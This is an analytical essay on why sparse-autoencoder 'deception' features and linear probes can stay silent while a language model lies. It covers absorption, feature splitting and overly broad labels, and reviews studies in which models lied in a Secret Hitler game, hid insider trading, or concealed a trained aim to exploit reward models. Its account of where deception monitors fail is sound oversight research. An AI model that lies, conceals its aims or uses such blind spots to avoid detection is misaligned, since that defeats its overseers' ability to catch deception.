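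Dictionary size also matters. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with larger dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption scores worsened in every design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

A wider SAE dictionary is more likely to include a feature for a rare concept, which supports the second premise of the argument from silence. But it also contains more specific features that can absorb the general ones, which weakens the third premise and makes it harder to defend the whole argument. A team that trains a larger SAE because it suspects a missing feature could end up with a less sensitive "deception" feature than it had before.

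### From "starts with S" to "deception"

The same mechanism could easily affect a "deception" feature. Let *p* be the direction for deception, and *c* the direction for hiding a trade from a manager. A model that conceals an insider trade in a report might have activations close to *p* + *c*. If the SAE has learned a merged feature for this situation, that feature fires and the "deception" feature stays at zero, even though the activations contain the deception direction at full strength.

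The "deception" feature could still fire reliably on the liars in novels and news stories that gave it its label, so a researcher who watched only that feature would have no reason to suspect a problem. The merged feature might have a label such as "confidential trades", which doesn't mention deception, just as a label for feature 1085 would probably mention the word "short" and not the letter S.

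This is an inference, because researchers have measured absorption mainly on spelling, and there doesn't seem to be a published measurement for deception or other safety-relevant concepts. The nearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs underperformed at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Absorption could cause this result, but so could missing features.

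There is evidence that absorption isn't limited to spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi measured it in GPT-2 Small for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. The lowest mean absorption score among the three standard SAE designs they compared was 46.4%. But these categories are concrete and have obvious members, unlike deception.

Absorption may be less complete for deception than for spelling. The word "short" always starts with S, but a model might represent some hidden trades as deceptive and others as ordinary discretion. In the toy model, when the specific feature did not always occur with the general one, the general feature still fired, but more weakly.

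The specific concept must also be common enough in the SAE's training data to have its own feature. An SAE trained mostly on web text may have no feature for hiding a trade from a manager. With no such feature to absorb the general one, "deception" might still fire. Absorption is therefore more likely with familiar kinds of deception, such as phishing emails or tax fraud, than with very rare ones.

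On the other hand, if absorption doesn't need a strict hierarchy, the absorbing feature might not represent a kind of deception. A feature for quarterly trading reports could take over part of the deception direction even though most such reports are honest. A researcher who checked every feature that represents a subtype of deception would overlook it, and the trading-report feature's firing would be weak evidence of whether a particular report was deceptive.

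The method that Chanin and colleagues used for letters could settle some of this. Researchers would train a probe on labelled examples of deception, find the SAE features that best match the probe, and examine the deceptive cases that the probe detects but those features miss. They would need to report results separately for each kind of deception, since an average could hide a total failure on one kind. The main obstacle is again finding cases that researchers can confidently label as deception.

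### Matryoshka SAEs

The leading remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which consists of several dictionaries of increasing size, each containing all the smaller ones. Training penalises the reconstruction error of each dictionary separately.

The earlier example shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general feature but not the specific one. When the vector is *p* + *c*, this dictionary can reproduce *p* but not *c*, leaving a squared error of 1. If the general feature is silent, the dictionary misses both, and the squared error is 2. Silencing the feature would reduce the sparsity penalty by at most 0.59λ but add 1 to the error, so training keeps it active unless λ is very large. The specific feature, which belongs only to the larger dictionary, can then represent *c* alone.

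This protection works only if the general feature is in a smaller dictionary than the specific ones. In one common arrangement, the smallest dictionary has 1/32 of all the features, or about 2,000 out of 65,000. Features for punctuation, grammar and common topics would probably fill most of it, because they reduce the error on far more tokens. A "deception" feature could well end up in the same outer group as its special cases, where they can still absorb it.

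In tests on Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven designs they compared. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, which left a larger error term in which a concept could be lost. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) supports the idea that this trade-off is worthwhile. On artificial activations with known concepts, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the concepts best of five designs, despite explaining less of the variance.

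The Matryoshka SAE's advantage may depend on the model. Among the standard designs that Dalili and Mahdavi tried on GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, had the lowest rate of complete absorption on first letters (21.4%), not the Matryoshka SAE.

### Newer designs

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to improve on the Matryoshka design by keeping its most useful features. They trained an SAE, selected the features that contributed most to the model's predictions, froze those features' encoder rows, and trained again. After seven rounds of 500 million tokens each, they had a core of 197 features, which they built into new SAEs. The new SAEs had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but automatic labels described their features much less accurately at the sparsest settings. Finding the core takes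 a lot of compute, but training each new SAE with it takes no more than usual.

*C²R* (2026) adds a term to a BatchTopK SAE's loss to make its features more consistent across samples. It reports the lowest absorption of any method with high reconstruction quality, but the comparison leaves out Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of features into the dictionary. It measures absorption on first-letter features, and *C²R* appears to do the same, so it is unclear how much either design would help with abstract concepts.

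Dalili and Mahdavi make a larger change. Their design, SASA, replaces single features with small groups, each with six decoder columns in the GPT-2 version. The SAE limits how many groups are active but doesn't charge for using several columns within an active group. A general concept and its variants can therefore share a group, and there is less to gain by silencing the general part. The results were much better than those of the SAEs they compared it with:

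| Model and test | Comparison SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, first letters, complete absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, concept families, mean score | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B, first letters, complete absorption | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B, first letters, mean score | 66.1% | 25.9% |

On GPT-2 Small, SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, while the best of the three standard designs preserved 99.7%. SASA's groups were also harder to describe. Predictions from their automatic labels were right 83.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the standard designs.

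Part of the improvement on concept families may come from using larger units, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored a whole SASA group against individual features of the other SAEs. When they cut the groups from six columns to two, the mean score worsened from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best standard design. SASA also did better on the first-letter tests, which scored individual columns in every SAE. Larger units could still help someone relying on silence, since a group that covers many kinds of deception should miss fewer of them.

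Whichever design a team chooses, a good absorption score may no longer hold after the model changes. Pruning, for example, removes some of a model's weights so that it takes fewer resources to run. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) warn in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that if a team applies the old SAE to the pruned model, individual features can go silent while the overall reconstruction scores stay high.

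### Looking past the silent feature

Absorption hides a concept from one feature but leaves it in the reconstruction. Researchers can therefore look for it without training a new SAE. If *d* is the general feature's decoder column, dᵢ the column of feature *i*, and fᵢ its value, they can add up what all the active features contribute along *d*:

Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · d)

In the example with "short", *d* is the direction *p*. The general feature contributes nothing, but the merged feature contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1, which is what the general feature would have contributed without absorption. This check requires no labelled examples, and it works even if the absorbing feature has an unhelpful label.

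It would be less reliable in practice because, when a model stores many concepts in overlapping directions, unrelated features also have small components along *d*, which together could look like a faint sign of deception. The sum also omits anything that is only in the reconstruction error. Researchers could instead project the original activations onto *d*, which would include the error but also more noise. With either method, they would need a positive control before treating a low value as evidence of honesty.

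## Narrow features under broad labels

Absorption leaves a general feature that misses some cases. A wide dictionary may instead have no general feature, only several narrow ones that each cover part of the concept. Researchers call this feature splitting. Suppose a "deception" feature has split into ten, and only one of them is labelled "deception". That feature could fire every time the model deceives in one particular way and stay silent when it deceives in the ways the other nine cover.

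The researcher is watching too few features, but which premise of the argument from silence fails depends partly on wording. If the narrow feature counts as the dictionary's deception feature, the third premise is false, because that feature doesn't always fire when the activations represent deception. If the whole family of features counts, the fourth premise is false, because the label picks out only one of them.

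### How one feature becomes several

Anthropic researchers first described splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on all base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 features, one of which fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text. Together, the three seemed to cover what the single feature had covered.

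The same thing happens in much larger dictionaries. The dictionary of 1 million features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had a "San Francisco" feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recounts that this became two features in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million.

The training loss explains why. Suppose a concept with direction *p* always occurs in one of several contexts, and context *i* adds its own direction cᵢ. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so the activation vector is p + cᵢ. An SAE can represent it in three ways:

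| Features in the dictionary | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One general feature for *p* | 1 | λ |
| A general feature for *p*, plus one for each cᵢ | 0 | 2λ |
| One merged feature for each p + cᵢ | 0 | 1.41λ |

A small dictionary has too few features to give each context its own, so it learns the general feature. When a larger dictionary has enough features for every context, the merged features give the lowest total loss unless λ is above about 2.4. The general feature is then redundant and disappears.

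Absorption involves the same merging, but the concept also occurs in cases that no merged feature covers, so the general feature remains to cover those.

### Finding the pieces

Chanin and colleagues found a simple split while studying first letters. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, two features matched the direction for "starts with L". Feature 7112 fired on words with a lower-case "l", and feature 7657 on words with a capital "L". A researcher watching only one of them would miss every word in the other case. The split is easy to see, though, and counting a firing by either feature mostly solves the problem.

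To detect splits automatically, the researchers used a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that may use only *k* features of the SAE. They trained it with one feature, then two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. Adding a second feature raised the score sharply for "L". It hardly changed the score for "N", so one feature performed nearly as well as a few. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

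Absorbed cases are much harder to anticipate, since nothing about the word "short" suggests that a feature for words starting with S would fail to activate on it. Pooling a letter's split features would not recover these cases, because Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption only when all of those features are silent.

Some splits are less tidy than upper and lower case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simple two-way distinction about position in a sentence that was spread over at least ten features in GPT-2 Small. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts with no evident theme and little overlap with the other sets. Someone reading the labels would have had no reason to group the features. If deception splits like this, finding the features will require labelled examples of deception.

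The newest evidence suggests that splitting is less inevitable than it seemed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. So the larger dictionaries kept most features and mainly added narrower ones.

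Some general features disappeared for a while. With 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" fired on at least 88% of inputs for each of four longer prefixes. With 2,048, the best remaining feature for "a" fired on all the "ah" inputs but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as". Three narrower features fired on 87% of "ab" inputs, 89% of "ap" and 78% of "as". A researcher who watched all four features would therefore have caught most of the inputs that the "a" feature missed.

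A good general feature for "a" came back in still larger dictionaries. The dip also vanished when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest ones, which suggests that overly strict sparsity was the main cause. People who train their own SAEs may therefore be able to avoid the dip by loosening the sparsity. However, prefixes are much simpler than deception, and embedding models don't write replies in which they could deceive anyone.

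### How reliably features fire on similar texts

The best measurement of how often features miss relevant text comes from Tian and colleagues. Their method starts with 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, drawn from a sample of 2 million tokens. Each excerpt includes the ten tokens on either side of the one where the feature fires. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity score is the share of these that also activate it.

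Their main test used an SAE with about 1 million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. The rest either fired too rarely to provide 15 excerpts or often failed to fire on their own excerpts when the surrounding text was removed.

Most of the 2,061 features scored well, but a feature can have a good label and still fail to fire on many of the texts that fit it. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (just under 2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Eight never fired on the new texts, although in three of those cases the reason may have been that the words meant to activate the feature came right at the start of the text.

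Poorly written texts could have made other features look worse than they are, so the researchers checked 102 examples by hand without knowing where each came from. Of 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature, they judged 79% indistinguishable from the feature's real excerpts and only one unrelated. Of the held-out texts that did activate the feature, they judged 83% indistinguishable. Poor writing therefore didn't cause most of the misses.

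Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including the Matryoshka SAE. At a given width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

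An average sensitivity of 0.86 would make a feature's silence quite good evidence that the model isn't in the labelled state. With a false-positive rate of 1%, silence would lower a 20% probability of deception to about 3%. But there are several reasons not to assume that a "deception" feature is this sensitive.

Ten texts are too few to establish that any one feature is reliable. A feature with a perfect score could still have a true sensitivity as low as 74%, by the usual 95% standard. The study also excludes features that fire less than about once in every 130,000 tokens, and a feature for covering up a failed test would probably be far rarer than that. Rare features may well be less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), paraphrasing the text preserved only about 69% of their activations.

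Features that depend on a long context were also likely to drop out, because each excerpt was only about 21 tokens long. This matters for deception, since whether "All tests passed" is true or a lie can depend on what happened thousands of tokens earlier. In the 112 smaller SAEs, this filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

The test's most important limit is that the new texts resemble those that already activate the feature. If a feature labelled "deception" fires only on phishing emails, its 15 excerpts and the ten new texts will all come from phishing emails. The feature could score 100% and still be silent on every other kind of deception. The test measures sensitivity to whatever the feature responds to, which may be much narrower than its label.

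### Labels that are too broad

Starting from the label reveals this second kind of gap. He and colleagues had a language model write texts that fit a feature's label, then measured whether the feature fired. Many of the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. Some of them described a far larger category than the feature responds to:

| Label | What the feature seems to respond to | Text written from the label | Activation |
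|---|---|---|---|
| Coding syntax and web development | The programming language Dart | An instruction about an HTML button | 0 |
| Third-person verbs ending in "-s" | "Hates" in film titles | A sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report | 0 |

Both labels are understandable. Dart is a programming language that people use for web development, and "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". Someone who read either label next to its feature's top texts would probably have accepted it. The error shows only when someone tests the feature on a text that fits the label but differs from those examples.

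These cases are hand-picked, but the overall figures are also poor. Across six combinations of model and layer, between 16% and 38% of texts written from Neuronpedia's standard labels activated the feature to more than half of its recorded maximum. That is a demanding standard, and some of the other texts must have activated the feature more weakly, but a monitor with a high threshold would miss those too. With labels from the explainer that He and colleagues trained, the range rose to between 27% and 58%.

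During its training, the explainer first described one feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that description met the standard. Its final description mentioned the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, including their cancellation and fate, and all of the texts written from it met the standard. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found in early trials that adding an automatic label to the 15 excerpts made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

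The feature under a broad label such as "deception" might respond only to fraud trials, to unfaithful spouses in novels, or to the word "deceive" and its synonyms. Its silence while a model writes a false progress report would then be almost no evidence that the model isn't being deceptive, however reliably the feature fires on its own subject. A researcher could find out what it responds to fairly easily, by having a language model write about many kinds of deception and recording which kinds activate the feature. This would correct the label, but it would still test the feature only on texts about deception, not on a model that is deceiving someone.

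### Features that depend on the training run

Even a perfectly labelled feature may exist only by chance, because an SAE begins training with random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a partner in the other SAE with a similar encoder row and decoder column.

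Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these had good labels, so each run missed interpretable features that another run had found. They note that some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that it "will never lie". If each run gives a different list, the silence of every feature on one list can't establish that the model will never lie.

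Later work found less instability. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all of them and 10% in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them hardly affected the model's predictions. They also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs often find the same information but divide it into different features. Longer training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

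But these figures may overstate how often matched features from two runs are silent on the same inputs, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by their decoder columns, and a feature's silence depends on its encoder. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical decoder columns and never fire on the same input. They compared runs by when and how strongly features fire, and found that the weakest and rarest features accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, though together they made up about 10% of the dictionary's total activity. Features for unusual kinds of deception would probably be in this group.

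In a tiny model trained on children's stories, they also found two features from different runs that shared the top words "mom", "dad" and "my". By their measure, 99% of the first feature's activity on stories about families corresponded to the second, but only 55% of the second's corresponded to the first. The two would probably get the same label, though the first covers much less. A researcher who had only the first couldn't tell from its label that it was so narrow.

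Training several SAEs is therefore a useful check. If a feature for some kind of deception appears in 30% of runs, a single SAE will probably lack it, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will have it. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined features from several runs into a new SAE. Choosing the features that reappeared most often made the dictionary more stable, with little or no loss in reconstruction quality. But this selection could make arguments from silence less reliable, because it discards rare features that only a few runs found.

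### Watching a whole family

The obvious remedy for splitting is to watch every feature in the family and treat the model as silent only if all of them are. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines splitting as the case where a broad feature is roughly the union of narrower ones that barely overlap, which explains why this remedy should work. But each added feature brings its own false positives.

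Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of deception and a dictionary has one feature for each. Each feature fires on 90% of transcripts with its own kind of deception and, independently of the others, on 1% of all other transcripts. Of 1,000 transcripts, 200 involve deception. The last row of the table adds 90 features that have relevant-sounding labels but respond to something else. Each of these also fires on 1% of transcripts.

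| Features watched | Deceptive transcripts flagged (of 200) | Honest transcripts flagged (of 800) | Probability of deception after silence | Probability of deception after firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 19% | 71% |
| 10 | 182 | 76 | 2.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 193 | 507 | 2.5% | 28% |

Watching the ten relevant features makes silence far more informative. A flag is about as informative as before, because false positives and correct detections both rise roughly tenfold. The 90 extra features add almost nothing except false alarms. Silence from all 100 would be just as good evidence of honesty as silence from the ten, but fewer than half of the honest transcripts would produce it.

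False alarms matter more when deception is rare. If only one transcript in 1,000 involved deception, the ten features would flag about 105 honest transcripts for every deceptive one. To bring the family's false-positive rate back to 1%, a team would have to raise the thresholds until each feature's rate fell to about 0.1%, which would reduce sensitivity. A smaller increase would be enough if the features tended to fire on the same honest transcripts, as features for similar topics may do.

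So a team needs to include the right features and leave out most of the others, and labels are a poor guide for choosing them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined five features from one SAE that all seemed to be about coffee, and found that their descriptions were inadequate for telling them apart. A k-sparse probe is a better way to choose features, and it can also learn how much weight to give each one. But it needs labelled examples of deception and can only find features for the kinds in those examples, so the whole family would still be silent for any other kind.

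## Deception features in models known to be lying

The most direct way to find out how often a "deception" feature misses lies is to monitor it while a model is lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a game in which lying is the easiest way to win. Most of the features the researchers expected to fire stayed silent. The study was small, had no computing budget, and did not establish why.

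### The game and its lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden roles. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist, and one is the Fascist Leader, who wins by getting elected President within ten rounds. The model receives a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and takes over in the sixth as the Fascist Leader, who is now a candidate. Two players demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and a new President can pardon offenders. If the model says it is a Liberal, the transcript shows that this is false.

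All 38 models in the study lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the rates for individual models are rough. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. To check whether the political theme mattered, the researchers replaced the parties with Snails and Slugs, and all six models they tried still lied.

The prompt includes an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", so DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they can't draw conclusions about spontaneous lying. This hardly matters for a positive control, which only requires lies that are certainly there. A more serious problem is that a model might treat the bluff as part of a role and not classify it as deceptive. Some models' written reasoning is evidence against this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reasoned that it could lie because the system couldn't verify its claim. But the feature tests used Gemma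 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Dormant features in Gemma

For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a public SAE with about 16,000 features and searched its labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". They name five of the features they examined:

| Feature | Label | During most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Dormant |
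| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Dormant |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Dormant |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Dormant |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |

The four dormant features were also mostly silent on reports from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its manager. Gemma was only processing another model's lie in this case, so the silence suggests that these features respond poorly even to the concept of deception when the text doesn't name it.

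DeLeeuw and colleagues describe the features as "dormant in most" lies, which implies a sensitivity below 50% in their sample. We can't estimate it more exactly because they don't report how many lies they examined, which tokens they checked or what threshold they used. Even a short list of results would have helped. If a feature stays silent in all of ten lies, its sensitivity is below 26% with 95% confidence. They also write in an appendix that features 14971, 1741 and 5665 "are consistently flagged", which contradicts their main text unless they mean that the label search kept finding them.

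The result could mean different things depending on which tokens the researchers checked. The full prompt introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and mentions lying several times (Gemma played a shortened version). If the features did not activate on passages like these, they fail to detect even explicit mentions of deception, and their labels are poor. If the researchers checked only the model's speech, the features might still activate on text about deception, but not when the model itself deceives.

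The active feature is also hard to interpret. Every player in this game has a secret role, so the "secrecy in interactions" feature might activate just as strongly when an honest Liberal speaks. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no games in which the model played honestly for comparison.

### Turning the features up and down

The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering it, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model writes. They tried more than 100 features, many with labels about deception, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the Slug Leader. It lied both when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 and when it was set to +1. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

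There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Raising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

The failed suppression adds less to the case against the labels than it seems to, because suppressing a feature that is already at zero during a lie changes nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report whether the Llama features were active before suppression. If some were, the lie evidently didn't depend on them.

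Steering can also fail with a direction that distinguishes lies from honest answers. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found such a direction in the activations of small models, but adding it to honest answers produced incoherent text in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies never restored the true answer.

### Insider trading without labels

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues analysed SAE features without using their labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade but didn't make it, or refused, as it did in most cases. Then, using SAEs for an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, they compared every feature's average activation in the responses that made the trade with its average in the refusals. These two groups formed visibly separate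 clusters on two-dimensional maps of the activations.

The most discriminating features in the smaller model had these labels:

- Quantity fields in structured data
- Securities market regulation
- Financial trading transactions
- Trade execution code patterns

None of the feature labels mentions deception, and they may well be accurate. A response that executes a trade contains quantities and trading commands, while a refusal is more likely to discuss regulation. A model can also make an illegal trade without lying about it, and the researchers didn't sort responses by whether the model concealed anything. The clusters show that SAE features can distinguish trading from refusing, which is easy to do from the text.

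There was no test on new responses either. With about 65,000 features and only 149 responses, many features will differ between the groups by chance. At a significance level of one in 1,000, about 65 features would appear to differ even if none really did.

So this experiment gives little support to the hopeful reading that the SAE contains a signal for deception which the labels miss. Such a signal might still exist in the game, but the researchers didn't run the same unlabelled comparison there.

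### A test that would separate the explanations

Several faults could explain why the labelled features stayed silent in the game. A more specific feature may have absorbed the deception direction. "Deception" may have split into narrow features, with the one for bluffing under another label. Or the labelled features may respond only to particular topics. This last explanation is the simplest for "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", since a party game is neither political speech nor news. It is less obvious for "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation".

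A modified game could tell these explanations apart. Researchers would vary the model's role and its claim separately:

| | Claims to be a Liberal | Claims to be a Fascist |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a Liberal | Truth | Lie |
| The model is a Fascist | Lie | Truth |

Each role and each claim appears once in a lie and once in a truth. A feature that merely tracks the Fascist role, or the words "I am a Liberal", therefore can't separate the lies from the truths. The researchers would then read the labelled features, all the other features, and the activations themselves. The explanations predict different results:

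| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Absorption | The labelled feature is silent on the lies, but other active features add a large amount along its decoder direction |
| Splitting | A few features with other labels fire on the lies and not on the truths |
| Difference of topic | The labelled feature fires on stories about betrayal, including true ones, and ignores lies on other subjects |
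| No feature in the dictionary | A probe on the activations separates lies from truths, but a classifier on the SAE features doesn't |
| No representation of lying | Neither method separates them |

Absorption and splitting could look alike, since in both cases a narrower feature fires during the game. To tell them apart, the researchers would also need to test other kinds of lie. An absorbed general feature should still fire on the kinds that no narrower feature has taken over, while a split feature should fire only on its own kind.

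The model won't often choose to tell a lie that loses it the game, so the researchers would have to write some of the claims themselves. Activations on a lie that someone else wrote may differ from those on a lie the model chose, so the researchers would do well to check the result on lies that models tell unprompted in the original game.

### Features that respond to concealment

Some researchers have found features that do respond when a model hides something. In 2026 an independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit biases in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to hide this aim. The researcher compared 3,573 pairs of replies, each with one reply that concealed the aim and one that confessed it. Of about 65,000 SAE features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing replies after a strict correction for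 testing so many features.

With this many pairs, however, a feature can pass the test and still be almost useless as a detector. A difference of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to pass. If the values were normally distributed, such a feature would be higher on a random concealing reply than on a random confession only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researcher also found that one of these features responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the question. These are plausible signs of evasion, but honest replies contain them too. The model was processing stored replies without the questions that had prompted them, so the features were responding to evasive text, not necessarily to an intention to conceal. Some of the pattern came from training, since one feature's difference was close to zero in the original Llama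 model and appeared only in the trained one, but another feature's difference was larger in the original.

It is also unclear whether the trained model knows what it is hiding. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked a model from the same project and the original Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden aims. The original falsely confessed to having one. The researchers conclude that models built on this Llama may be unable to report their trained aims, even if they answer honestly.

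Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success with labelled features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Lim and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it the word must stay hidden, and then asked for it. Starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", they traced connections between features by hand and kept 112 features that could flip the model's behaviour when steered.

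The ten most frequent of these features each appeared in 55% to 95% of the 100 prompts. Lowering all ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Lowering only "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" was equally effective, while other pairs from the top ten worked 45.8% of the time on average. Raising features was less reliable. Raising all ten made 21% of the open responses secretive, but it also made half of the secretive responses open.

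These features clearly influence whether the model keeps a secret. But Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information on instruction, so a model that declines to reveal a password counts as deceptive even if it says nothing false. The percentages cover all the prompts, whether or not the model gave the word away, so they aren't sensitivities. Their result fits well with the game, in which the secrecy feature fired and the deception features mostly didn't.

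The 2025 paper *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* identifies a few SAE features that are nearly always on under instructions to deceive and nearly always off under instructions to be truthful, or the reverse. This looks like stronger evidence for deception itself, but the features could be responding to the difference in instructions.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, and inserted a few of the tokens associated with those features into text with no reasoning. Depending on the model and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. The same test would work for the concealment features. If adding "As an AI language model" to a full confession activates them, they are detecting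 the phrase rather than concealment.

### How many lies probes catch

Researchers usually summarize a linear probe's performance with the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. The AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. To argue from the probe's silence, we need to know its sensitivity, the share of lies it flags, at the threshold in use.

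In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that its linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment and found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold for flagging a response. The probe scores a whole response by averaging over its tokens, but the code had calibrated the threshold on individual tokens. With a threshold calibrated on whole responses, the probe caught 73.2% of a set of roleplayed deceptions, down from 96%.

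*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a high AUROC can be misleading. Its probe for falsification by AI agents has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe also uses activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes transcripts written by Google's Gemini. It can therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but it can't measure Gemini's internal state.

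Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best results in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, some of which contain statements the model believes to be false. They trained several kinds of probe on it, including a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. One test used a model they had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The transformer probe caught 94% of the lies in these denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%.

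The last column of this table shows how far a silent probe would lower a 20% probability that the model is lying:

| Detector | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Apollo's probe, corrected threshold | 73.2% | 1% | 6% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 10% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 17% |
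| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Bird Labs | 94% | 2% | 1.5% |

The rows come from different models and different lies, so we can't use them to rank the detectors. They show that a silent probe can be strong evidence that a model isn't telling the kind of lie researchers tested the probe on. No "deception" feature in the game has a comparable figure.

False-positive rates can also change with the setting. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to confuse another team, and harmless habits such as double negatives set off the second team's deception probes.

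### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

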